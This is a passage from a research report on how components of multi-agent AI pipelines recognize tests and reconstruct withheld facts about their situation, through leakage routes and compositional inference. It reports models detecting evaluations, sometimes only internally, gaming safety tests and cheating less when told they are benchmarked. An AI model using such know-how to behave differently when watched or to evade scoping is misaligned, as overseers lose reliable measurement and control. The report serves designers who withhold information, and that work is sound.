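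In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o over several rounds to use more words beginning with vowels. A copy that had already learned Axolotl's description took four rounds to reach the level an ordinary copy reached after seven. At first it also called itself Axolotl more often, but this faded with further training, possibly because the new training had overwritten the old. Reading facts about a role can therefore help a model adopt it faster, even if the model later stops naming the role correctly.

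### Recognizing a test

Researchers have measured evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, better than any other inference a model makes about its real situation. They can count the model's mistakes because they know which tasks are tests.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognize tests. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), they showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from tests and which from real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools to carry out a longer job.

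Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer tests, more varied real conversations and twelve models. Each model read a finished transcript and answered up to five questions, chosen to suit that model, about whether the transcript came from a test. AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. But AUROC measures only how well a model ranks test transcripts above real ones, and the models also classified much ordinary work as tests. In a side experiment on real coding sessions, about half of their answers were that the session was a test.

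These figures come from asking the models directly, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports an OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that counted how often six models raised the possibility of a test without being asked. The study compared a safety test on respecting warnings with roughly similar situations from anonymized logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Depending on the model, the written reasoning described the situation as a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

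These percentages give an actual likelihood ratio to compare with the invented ones. The ranges don't show which test figure goes with which real figure, so the ratio for any one model could be anywhere from 2.4 to 18. If only one job in 1,000 were a test, even a ratio of 18 would leave the probability that a suspected job was a test below 2%. A model that trusted its suspicion every time would be wrong far more often than right. The labeller's suspicions could be just as unreliable, unless it had several clues that did not all come from the same feature of the task.

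Counting what models say also misses some of what they recognize. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes an analysis of the model's internal activity during behavioural tests. According to an online summary of the card, *Evaluation Awareness*, the analysis found signs in about 29% of transcripts that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested. Of individual turns, 6.5% had only internal signs, 0.8% had only a remark in the output and 0.3% had both. So about six in seven of the turns with clear signs of awareness showed none in the text. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar internal distinction in all six models it examined. A simple statistical classifier, using only the models' internal activity, separated test prompts from ordinary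 ones with an AUROC above 0.7. A designer therefore cannot conclude that the labeller has failed to work out its situation just because its output never mentions that situation.

Each generation of models is better at detecting tests than the last, according to OpenAI's account in Infobae. Measures of spoken test awareness do not always agree, however. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic found more of it in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7 or Mythos, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, showed the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) says the finding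 came from a laboratory called Neo Research and that the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' remarks that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which recognizing a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it varied independently. This may be changing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it came from a single artificial task. Fable 5.2 was also told about the test,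 so the result doesn't show whether it would behave the same way after working this out for itself.

### From a whole task to a fragment

All these measurements used whole conversations or complete jobs. But the models in *EvalDetectBench* resembled the labeller in that they read finished transcripts and judged them. The test transcripts recorded the judging model's own behaviour, as half of the labeller's do. A current model in the labeller's position would therefore have a good chance of telling that the transcripts come from a test. It might still not know that it has a stake in the result, which is also part of the withheld fact.

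Removing names from the transcripts may not hide who wrote them. When Li and colleagues had six models judge real transcripts the same models had produced, the writer's identity accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, mostly because of differences in style. Every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least test-like. But the experiment did not ask the judges to recognize their own writing, and they gave their own model family scores close to those they gave others, so it does not establish the first clue in the Bayesian example.

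A narrow fragment of a task lacks some of the clues that the whole task provides. According to Infobae, OpenAI says that stronger models notice inconsistent replies from tools, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response. Of these, a labeller without tools or obstacles could notice only the synthetic data. Needham and colleagues found higher scores on agentic transcripts, which is consistent with the idea that more material provides more clues, though those transcripts differed from the others in more than length.

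Other clues become misleading. One question Needham and colleagues used assumed that real interactions always come from a human user. Li and colleagues dropped it because it would misclassify automated work, such as sorting email in a pipeline, as a test. A scoped component sees almost only automated work. Its instructions are uniform, nobody chats with it, and its input may always look like an exam paper. It will constantly mistake real work for a test if it treats these features as signs of one, and it can infer very little from them if it has learned that they are normal.

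A component that sees many fragments can infer what no single fragment reveals. A clue with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 barely changes the odds, but 73 independent clues of that strength would turn odds of 1 to 999 into about even odds. A labeller that keeps thousands of transcripts in its context might find that many, though clues from the same two models would hardly be independent. The laboratory can limit this accumulation by giving each transcript to a fresh copy, which starts again from the prior. The copy can't see that a problem appears twice, so the second clue in the example is also lost, unless another component combines the copies' reports.

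None of these experiments measured role reconstruction, in which a component works out from what it sees which part it plays in the larger system. Measuring that requires a different test, because a component could have many possible roles, whereas "test or real work" has only two answers. Hsu and Arnesen's study suggests that what a model guesses matters. According to Infobae, runs in which a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it wrongly guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the input. The wrong guess may not have caused the failures, since some situations could have encouraged both. Still, a labeller without the facts could conclude that somebody is testing its resistance to trickery, rather than remain undecided, and start marking honest but unusual answers as attempts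 to deceive it.

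## By what routes do withheld facts come back when components are joined?

A labeller working alone has to infer its situation from its transcripts and marking scheme, but in a pipeline, another part of the system may put that information directly into its context. No copy learned about this comparison in training, so a designer can look for leaks by listing everything that adds text or data to a component's context.

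Seven routes are common, and engineers have a good reason for each of them.

| Route | Who writes it | Who reads it | Why engineers want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The orchestrator, or the engineers who wrote its templates | The component doing the job | The component needs to know its task |
| Outputs | The previous component | The next component | Each step builds on earlier results |
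| Shared memory and files | Any component, and often staff | Any component with access | Nobody has to repeat work or resend large files |
| Tool results and error messages | Programs and databases | The component using the tool | The component can check and correct its work |
| Logs | The software running the pipeline | Engineers, and sometimes components | They help to locate faults |
| Inherited context | The component that starts a new one | The new component | The new component needs no separate briefing |
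| Internal model states | The sending model, as it reads | The receiving model | They are fast and may lose less information than text |

Researchers have measured leakage on most of these routes, but nearly always using private data or task information. Their results show how freely information moves between components, but they don't measure how often a component learns about its own situation.

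### The orchestrator's instructions

The orchestrator in the laboratory's comparison is an ordinary program that fills in templates. The labeller's template needs only a marking scheme and a space for the transcript. But an engineer who wants the labeller to work carefully might add that the labels will help decide on the successor, which is most of the withheld fact. A job title or folder name could reveal the same thing.

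Some systems also give each component a lasting description of itself. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source framework for personal AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks for someone. The framework keeps a description of each agent across sessions, separate from the details of its current task, so that the agent behaves consistently. If the laboratory's components load a description that names their model and version, the labeller will know that it is a copy of the current model.

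An instruction not to use a fact can reveal that fact to the component. A labeller told "Do not favour the current model" can infer that the current model is probably one of those it is marking.

An engineer can read a fixed template and remove such sentences. This is harder when the orchestrator is a model that writes new instructions for each job. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 33 commercial models from ten companies divide information among roles. Each of its 110 scenarios describes a pipeline with two to six roles and supplies 7 to 13 fragments of information in shuffled order. Under a need-only rule, the orchestrator must give each role exactly the fragments it needs. One fragment in each scenario is a distractor, such as advice on how to format prompts, which may look useful to the orchestrator but which no role needs.

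In one scenario, a theorist analyses a mathematical problem and a coder writes a program to solve it. Each has a reviewer, and a dispatcher alternates between the two pairs. The fragment explaining how to review the analysis is meant only for the theory reviewer, so giving it to the theorist counts as a leak. All four need the fragment on what to report at the end of a turn, but the dispatcher doesn't, because it only receives those reports.

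For each scenario, the models listed the fragments that each role should receive and, as a separate task, wrote the actual prompts. Sun and colleagues ran both tasks with two orderings of the fragments, for a total of 14,520 evaluations. A model passed an evaluation only if every role received everything it needed and nothing else. For the written prompts, a program searched for words and phrases that distinguish each fragment from the others. A required fragment had to score at least 0.7, and any other fragment had to score below 0.3. The program agreed with human judges on 712 of 716 samples.

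The average pass rate was 17.2%. GPT-5.5 did best with 62.0%, followed by GPT-5.6 Terra with 42.7%, so a newer version was not necessarily better. More reasoning did not reliably help either. On a subset of 30 scenarios, GPT-5.5 passed 63.3% of the prompt-writing tasks at medium effort and 53.3% at both low and high effort. Sun and colleagues also asked three smaller models to work out what each role needed before writing the prompts, but this did not raise any of their pass rates.

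They counted one leak event each time a role received a fragment it did not need. In the listing task, the models averaged about 2.2 leak events per evaluation, and GPT-5.5 about 0.5. But GPT-5.5 did not leak least:

| Model | Pass rate, both tasks | Leak events per listing | Leak events without the distractor | Needed fragments supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 0.49 | 0.47 | 96% |
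| Claude Fable 5 | 31.4% | 0.40 | 0.01 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.8% | 0.25 | 0.00 | 64% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro withheld over a third of the information the roles needed, so its low leakage partly reflects how little it gave out. Claude Fable 5 supplied as much as GPT-5.5, and nearly all its leaks were the distractor. It almost never gave one role information that belonged to another, which matters more than the pass rate to a designer who needs to withhold a fact. These figures come only from the listing task. When the models had to write prompts, Claude Fable 5 included the distractor more often.

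The leaked fragments were task information, such as review criteria and rules for handling files, not situational facts. Sun and colleagues did not run the components, so the leaks may not have changed how the components would behave. They wrote the answer key and checked it as a team, without outside judges.

One of their hypothetical examples comes close to involving a situational fact. A test engineer has private tests for checking a coder's program, and the orchestrator shares them with the coder. The coder could then write a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. In the laboratory's comparison, the equivalent would be telling the labeller which transcripts an engineer plans to check by hand. That would be information about the labeller's overseers, and an orchestrator might include it simply because it concerns labelling.

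### Outputs passed along

The labeller should receive transcripts without model names, but the component that collects them can tell which model wrote each one and might add a helpful note that the successor declined to answer three problems. The component that later computes the statistics needs only "A" and "B" to group the labels. If it heads its columns "current" and "successor" instead, the report writer will see those words.

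A designer who reads only the final report will not see most of these exchanges. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how much more information passes between components than appears in their final output. They wrote 1,000 scenarios about healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, each with a store of private facts that the agents can use. The typical store has 29 facts, and the task needs three of them. To schedule an appointment, for example, an agent needs the patient's name and preferences but not the diagnosis. Two experts in the relevant field judged which facts each task required.

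The researchers ran each scenario on five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model did the task once as a single agent and once as a pair, with a coordinator delegating work to a worker. They counted any private fact that the task did not require as a leak, even if nobody outside the system could see it. This strict definition suits designers who rely on scoping, because they also want to keep facts from components inside the system. The researchers analysed 4,979 runs after excluding 21 incomplete ones.

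| Where a private fact leaked | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

The pair's final outputs leaked less than the single agent's, perhaps partly because the coordinator received a more structured task. But the agents usually told each other more than they needed to. In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, a message or the shared memory contained a leak but the final output did not. *AgentLeak* describes this figure as the share of violations that an output check would miss, but it is a share of all runs. An output check would have missed about 60% of the runs that leaked anything.

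For all five models, leaks were more common in messages than in final outputs. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 28.1% of runs had a leak in a message and 3.3% had one in the final output. With Mistral Large, the figures were 96.2% and 47.5%.

Half of the scenarios included an attempt to extract private data, but messages also leaked in 69.3% of the runs without an attack, so the attacks do not explain the overall rate. In a separate sample of runs without attacks, using four popular agent frameworks, the rates were only 28% to 35%. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute these lower rates to the absence of attacks, but that does not fit their own figure of 69.3%. The difference probably has more to do with how they set up the two tests, so the percentages are a poor guide to what another pipeline would leak. The models are also old, and the main experiment never used more than two agents.

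Most of the leaks were paraphrases. Exact markers and recognizable formats, such as account numbers, accounted for only 18%. A language model found the rest by judging whether a message conveyed the same information in other words. An expert reviewed 100 of the detected leaks and agreed that 94 were leaks. If the laboratory searched messages for the successor's name, it would similarly miss "the newer of the two systems".

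Situational facts could leak more often than the private data the experiment measured, because a component may have learned in training that medical records are sensitive but have no reason to think that a model's name is. They could also leak less often, since the labeller's colleagues may know only one or two facts worth withholding, whereas the agents in *AgentLeak* had many private facts in front of them. Two outputs could also reveal a withheld fact together even if neither reveals it alone, which the researchers did not measure.

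### Shared memory and files

Passing every result from one component to the next is slow, particularly when transcripts are long, so engineers often provide a shared folder or database. In the laboratory, the first component could save its transcripts there, the labeller could add its labels, and the report writer could read both. Unless the laboratory restricts access, the labeller can also open the report template and read its heading about which model to retire.

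In *AgentLeak*, every run with a leak in shared memory also had one in a message or the final output, so memory did not add to the number of runs with leaks. But memory can preserve a leak for components that start later, because a file remains until somebody deletes it, while a message goes to only one component.

People may write to the same store as the components. In SemaClaw, agents and their user share a set of notes, and either can immediately see the other's changes. This is convenient for someone working with a personal assistant, but in the laboratory, an engineer's note about retiring the current model would be available to every component that can search the notes.

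Agents also write summaries of their own work, because models can handle only limited context and may overlook details in the middle of a long one. According to Zhu and colleagues, a good summary keeps the constraints that still apply and the decisions that remain open, and drops the exploratory work. Such a summary is likely to keep situational facts. The report writer's summary might omit hundreds of results but keep the line "Still to decide: whether to retire the current model." If the system stores this summary and later searches the store for material relevant to labelling, it could add that line to the labeller's context before the labeller starts work.

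Limiting access to files should reduce these leaks, but someone must know in advance which files each component will need. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twelve models could judge this when acting as managers on 41 projects. Each manager created subagents, which are components that work under it, and chose the tools and folders each subagent could use. Some folders were irrelevant to the project. The researchers calculated what share of its available files each subagent opened.

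On average, no manager's subagents opened more than 50% of the files they were granted. Claude Fable 5 did best with 49.2%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 47.5%. Most managers were better at limiting tools, and their subagents typically used 67% to 80% of the kinds of tools they were granted. An unopened file is not a leak, and a sensible manager might grant some files in case they become useful. But if the labeller has access to files it does not need, it stays ignorant of their contents only as long as it does not open them.

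### Tool results and error messages

Each tool result becomes part of a component's context, so the programs and databases the component uses can give it facts that nobody put in its instructions.

Suppose the labeller runs a small program to check a mathematics answer, and the program fails. The error message might include the program's full path, including a folder called "successor-comparison", the username of the engineer who started the job and the name of the server. Software developers include such details because they make faults easier to fix, and the labeller may need some of them to correct its program. A database can reveal as much if the labeller requests one transcript and receives the whole record, including the name of the model that wrote the transcript.

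The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, into a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts access to outside systems and data. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that, despite some countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, who one of the human operators was, and when the institute had done some of its research. These are facts about the agent's situation, unlike the patient records and review criteria in the other experiments.

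OpenClaw worked alone in this test, so the result does not show that components leak such facts to one another. But if one of the laboratory's components with tools found the same kinds of facts, it could include them in its output or save them in the shared folder, and a labeller without tools might then learn them.

Information also flows from components to their tools. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested each model in 100 of their scenarios and found that agents sent unneeded private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of them, depending on the model. A tool might include such data in its reply or save it where another component can read it. For example, the report writer could search a shared archive for "reports on retiring the current model", and the archive could then suggest that search to the labeller.

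### Logs

A pipeline's log may contain the instructions, messages, tool results and error messages of every component. It may also contain the components' written reasoning, including ideas that never appear in their outputs.

In the same 100 scenarios, El Yagoubi and colleagues found private data more often in the logs than in the data agents sent to tools. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unneeded private data appeared in the logs in 85% of scenarios and in the data sent to tools in 74%. The researchers attribute the difference to cases where the model considered private information in its reasoning but decided not to send it.

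A log reveals nothing to the labeller if only engineers can read it, but components are useful for finding faults, so the labeller may be shown part of the log when its labels are wrong. Suppose it marks 40 answers as evasive when the marking scheme has no such category for that problem. The orchestrator could send it the relevant log entries and ask it to correct the labels. If those entries include the instructions of neighbouring components, the labeller may learn in one step what the designer had kept out of its instructions, files and tools.

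### Context inherited by a new component

Many agents can start other agents to help with part of a job. A new agent works better if it knows what has already happened, and the simplest way to tell it is to copy the context of the agent that started it.

Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, distinguish three arrangements, in which a new agent, or "child", inherits all of its parent's memory, a selected part of it or none. They found that in OpenClaw a child could receive its parent's complete working state, including chat history and tool settings, even when its task required only a small part of that information. Any agents that the child started in the same way could inherit the information too. Two other frameworks they examined, Hermes and Agent Zero, use only helpers that start with a prepared prompt for a single task, so a helper inherits only what its prompt includes.

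The laboratory's ordinary program has no conversation to pass on. Suppose the laboratory replaces it with a model that acts as the orchestrator, and an engineer tells that model why the comparison matters and what will happen to the loser. If the orchestrator then starts a labeller with a copy of its whole context, the labeller receives the engineer's explanation along with the marking scheme. Nobody decided to tell the labeller, and someone checking the prompt the orchestrator wrote for it would find nothing wrong.

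Correcting the leak afterwards may not help. Cai and colleagues point out that parent and child usually work independently once the child starts, so later changes to the parent's memory do not reach the child. If an engineer notices the explanation and deletes it from the orchestrator's context, labellers already running will still have it.

In a security study, Cai and colleagues showed that a harmful instruction in one agent could spread to agents it started. They did not measure how often these child agents learn situational facts. But a method that copies the whole context will copy any situational facts in it, whether or not the child notices them.

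### Internal states passed in place of text

All the routes so far carry text or files that a person could read. Components that run on the same model can also exchange the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

A language model processes text in many layers. At each layer, it stores two sets of numbers for every small piece of text, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text each time it writes another word. These stored numbers are its KV cache. If one component sends its cache to another, the receiver can continue roughly as if it had read the sender's context itself. The sender doesn't have to write out what it knows, the receiver doesn't have to read it, and the cache can preserve details that a short message would omit. Copies of one model can use each other's caches without translating the numbers, so the laboratory's components could easily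 use this method.

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) compared passing caches with passing ordinary text messages. Several specialist components each received different evidence, and a coordinator had to combine it to answer a question. On 65 problems with the model Qwen3-4B, the coordinator gave exactly the right answer 33.8% of the time with caches and 23.1% with text. The evidence for this difference was not statistically strong, but it was stronger on a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers. When the researchers removed a specialist with essential evidence, 10 of 21 correct answers changed, so at least some answers depended on the contents of that specialist's cache.

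The specialists also sent short written statements, which a verifier component could check. The verifier could not read the caches, which came to about 279 megabytes per problem. Brito and Baquero showed that someone who controlled a specialist could change the coordinator's answer through the cache while the written statement still looked plausible. But they were studying tampering and did not measure whether the caches leaked private or situational facts.

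A cache is hard for a person to inspect because it is large and because its numbers do not correspond to words in any fixed way. Their meaning depends on the model that produced them. Researchers can train a classifier to look for a particular kind of information, as they have done to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. But even if a classifier finds no trace of the withheld fact, the receiving model may be able to use information in the cache that the classifier missed. A digital signature can show that nobody changed the cache on its way to the receiver, but it does not show what the cache contains.

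A cache can also carry information that the sender might leave out of a written message. A component selects what goes into a message, even if it often includes too much, but its cache is computed from everything it has read, including its own instructions. If the laboratory's first component sent the labeller its full cache instead of a set of anonymous transcripts, the cache could carry the names of both models. An engineer reading the log might see only a transfer of several hundred megabytes of numbers.

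## How do harmless fragments add up to a withheld fact?

Two messages that are harmless separately can reveal a withheld fact to a component that receives both. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) calls this compositional leakage. Because of it, an engineer who knows every route into the component's context and removes each message that reveals the fact by itself may still fail to withhold the fact. Information theory, the mathematical study of communication, gives exact rules for when compositional leakage can happen.

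### Measuring what a fragment reveals

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fact that is equally likely to be true or false has one bit of uncertainty, like a fair coin toss. The uncertainty is smaller if one answer is more likely, and zero if the answer is certain. The uncertainty of a secret S is called its entropy, H(S).

The mutual information between S and a fragment X is the average amount by which seeing X reduces the uncertainty about S:

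I(S;X) = H(S) − H(S|X)

Here H(S|X) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing X. Suppose the labeller assigns a 50% probability to the laboratory retiring the losing model, and a note then leads it to assign 90% to one answer or the other. Its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the note carries 0.53 bits of information about the secret. If X and S are statistically independent, their mutual information is zero, and no reader, however capable, can learn anything about S from X alone.

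That guarantee helps a designer who can't predict which inferences a model will draw. But mutual information is an average, and small values can be misleading. If only one labelling job in 1,000 is a comparison with the successor, there are only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the current job is one. A rule that allowed 0.05 bits of leakage would let the orchestrator tell the labeller outright whether it is.

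### Two fragments that reveal nothing separately

Let S be a secret with the value 0 or 1, and let R be 0 or 1 according to a fair coin toss. One component receives R. Another receives S XOR R, which is 0 if S and R are the same and 1 if they differ. R is independent of S, so it gives no information about S. Neither does S XOR R, because the coin toss makes it equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever S is. But a component that has both fragments can work out S, because S equals R if S XOR R is 0 and is the opposite of R if S XOR R is 1.

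A blind comparison has the same structure. Suppose the laboratory tosses a coin to decide which model is called "A" and which is called "B", and wants to keep its components from learning whether the current model is ahead.

| Is the current model ahead? (S) | Current model's letter (R) | Letter that is ahead (S XOR R) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (1) | A (0) | A (1) |
| Yes (1) | B (1) | B (0) |
| No (0) | A (0) | B (0) |
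| No (0) | B (1) | A (1) |

A component that sees only the interim result, "B is ahead", or only the file matching letters to models cannot tell whether the current model is winning or losing. A component that receives both can work it out.

Asking each component separately what it believes would not reveal that together they can work out the withheld fact. In an example from Chu and Shen's *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which connector arrived. Each correctly gives a 50% chance that the two match, although their combined knowledge is enough to tell whether they do.

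Synergy is information that exists only in a combination of sources. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses a method that divides the information from two sources into four parts: what only the first provides, what only the second provides, what both provide, and synergy. Checks on single components can find the first three parts but not synergy.

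Checking every pair of fragments would not be enough either, because someone can use more coin tosses to divide a secret among ten fragments so that any nine of them reveal nothing. The checks would have to cover combinations of every size, and twenty fragments have more than a million of those, compared with 190 pairs.

### The chain rule

The chain rule gives the total information in two fragments:

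I(S;X,Y) = I(S;X) + I(S;Y|X)

The last term is the information that Y provides to someone who already has X. In the XOR example, the first fragment provides 0 bits and the second then provides 1. If Y is a copy of X, the last term is 0, even if Y would reveal a lot to someone who didn't have X.

Whether a message is safe depends on what the receiver already knows. The interim result "B is ahead" is harmless to the labeller if the labeller has never seen the file of letters, but it reveals the secret to the component that wrote the file. A filter that checks only the text of each message cannot tell these cases apart. It would also need a record of what the receiver already has, including what it learned in training.

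The chain rule also lets the designer check the full set of fragments that a component receives instead of a million combinations. Mutual information is never negative, so adding a fragment can't reduce the total information about the secret. If the full set carries none, no selection from it does either.

### What a message can add

The data-processing inequality covers what happens when a component turns an input X into an output M. If M depends on S only through X, then

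I(S;M) ≤ I(S;X)

A component can summarize, translate or reason about its input, but its output cannot contain more information about a secret than the input did. This rule, called the data processing inequality, is the mathematical form of Drexler's principle that a component cannot transfer information it does not have. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies the inequality to messages between agents to argue that a single agent with the full context can do at least as well as several agents that see only each other's messages.

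The inequality gives designers a reason to check what information the first component receives before that component passes any of it to the others.

But the inequality limits only what a receiver can infer from the output alone. Suppose an upstream component has S XOR R and passes it to a component that already has R. The upstream component's input contained no information about S, but the receiver can now compute S. To establish that the message is safe, the designer would have to consider the upstream component's input together with everything the receiver has.

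The inequality also doesn't account for how hard the information is to find. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that the argument for single agents depends on the assumption that a model can extract information as well from a long context as from a short one. Real models overlook things, so the labeller might miss one line about retirement in a 300-page log and then read it in another component's half-page summary. The labeller would learn more from the summary even though it contains no more information than the log.

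### Collecting fragments from several agents

Patil and colleagues measured compositional leakage in 119 invented scenarios. In each one, several agents, called defenders, have separate tables of data, and no single table contains the secret. In one example, the first table links customer numbers to names, the second links them to purchases, and the third contains insurance claims. Someone who combines the tables can see that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and can infer that he is probably checking himself for heart problems.

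An adversary, played by Qwen3-32B, questions the defenders one at a time and then draws a conclusion. The researchers also tested harmless inferences that required several tables, to see whether a defence against leakage would prevent useful work.

The adversary received a correct plan, prepared from the known answers. For example, to find out who flew to Honolulu at the company's expense, the plan was to look up the flights, ask one defender how the employees paid, ask another for their names and departments, and ask a third whether a manager had approved the trips.

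Without the plan, an adversary would have to discover which fragments reveal the secret and who has them. It would sometimes fail, so Patil and colleagues treat their leakage rates as an approximate upper limit. But the limit concerns only planning. A stronger model with the same plan might extract more, because Qwen3-32B still had to ask the questions and combine the answers, and it failed in about a third of the harmless cases as well.

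The researchers tried three models as defenders. In the baseline, the defenders reasoned step by step about each question but had no instructions about sensitive combinations.

| Defenders | Defence | Sensitive inferences that succeeded | Harmless inferences that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Baseline | 68.9% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Guessing intent | 11.2% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Voting | 13.5% | 70.2% |
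| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Baseline | 65.9% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Guessing intent | 3.4% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Voting | 10.1% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | Baseline | 29.5% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5 | Guessing intent | 5.8% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5 | Voting | 12.0% | 66.3% |

In the baseline, only GPT-5 distinguished between sensitive and harmless inferences. Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro allowed both equally often, so they apparently did not distinguish between them, even though Patil and colleagues count every failed sensitive inference as "blocked".

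In the first defence, called theory of mind, each defender reviews all the questions it has received and guesses what the questioner wants to find out. It refuses to answer if the questioner seems to be collecting most of a sensitive combination. This stopped nearly all the leaks, but success on harmless questions fell by 12 to 13 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by only two points for GPT-5.

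In the second defence, the defenders share their records of questions and answers and vote on each new question, which is refused if any defender votes to refuse. Voting let through more sensitive inferences than guessing intent did, but harmless success rose slightly for all three models. Extra chances to refuse should not make harmless questions easier to answer, so the rise may be chance or a side effect of the different prompts.

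A stricter measure counted a pair of inferences as a success only if the harmless one succeeded and the matching sensitive one failed. The best result, from Gemini 2.5 Pro with voting, was just 61.8% of pairs. In the rest, the defenders leaked the secret, prevented useful work, or both.

Both defences depended on a list of sensitive combinations. When the researchers gave the defenders this list and the history of questions, without asking them to guess intent or vote, leakage fell to 7.9% with GPT-5 but remained at 70.2% with the less capable Qwen3-32B.

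### Combining fragments without an adversary

The components in a pipeline normally have no adversary questioning them and no plan for finding secrets. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single agent would combine fragments anyway while doing an ordinary task.

In the main example, a user asks an assistant to process a weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about non-compete agreements. It then sends the user's manager a report suggesting that the user may be looking for another job. The task did not require this conclusion, and no single tool result revealed it.

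In 1,000 constructed cases, separate tool results were harmless but together supported a sensitive conclusion. Six models, including GPT-5.4, stated or clearly implied that conclusion in 88.6% of cases on average. The rate was 78.7% when the conclusion required two fragments and 93.4% when it required five. The additional fragments may have raised the rate by giving the models more hints, even though there was more to combine.

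These rates don't estimate how often agents leak in ordinary use, because Qiao and colleagues designed the cases to contain a sensitive conclusion, and every fragment came in a tool result that the model needed for its task. But the results suggest that compositional leakage doesn't require the plan that Patil and colleagues supplied. A model may combine fragments already in its context without anyone asking it to.

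A model can also draw a conclusion without stating it. Qiao and colleagues examined the written reasoning of four models and found the sensitive conclusion there, but not in the final answer, in 11% of runs. Those runs may be acceptable for privacy, but a designer who relies on scoping has to count them as failures, because the component has worked out the fact. Instructions to disclose only necessary information were of limited use, since the average leakage rate never fell below 69.8%.

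*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, concludes that controls on individual steps are less effective against composition than against any other kind of disclosure it covers.

### Does leakage grow with the length of the chain?

In many pipelines, each component receives only the output of the one before it. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) studies how much information such a chain can leak if a designer checks each agent separately.

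Each of the n agents has its own secret, S₁ to Sₙ, and produces an output, O₁ to Oₙ. An output can depend on the agent's secret, the previous output and any public inputs. The designer ensures that the first agent's output carries at most ε₁ bits about that agent's own secret, the second agent's at most ε₂, and so on. Asif and Amiri's theorem limits what the final output can reveal about all the secrets together:

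I(Oₙ; S₁,…,Sₙ) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻¹ε₁ + 2ⁿ⁻²ε₂ + … + εₙ

If each of n agents has the same limit ε, the bound on the total is (2ⁿ − 1)ε. It grows exponentially with the length of the chain, from 3ε for two agents to 31ε for five and 1,023ε for ten. The first agent has the most weight, and Asif and Amiri recommend stronger controls at the beginning of a chain.

The theorem assumes that the secrets are independent of one another and that an earlier secret can affect later outputs only through the messages passed along the chain. But the steps used in the proof give a much lower limit if one starts with the last agent. By the chain rule,

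I(Oₙ; S₁,…,Sₙ) = I(Oₙ; Sₙ) + I(Oₙ; S₁,…,Sₙ₋₁ | Sₙ)

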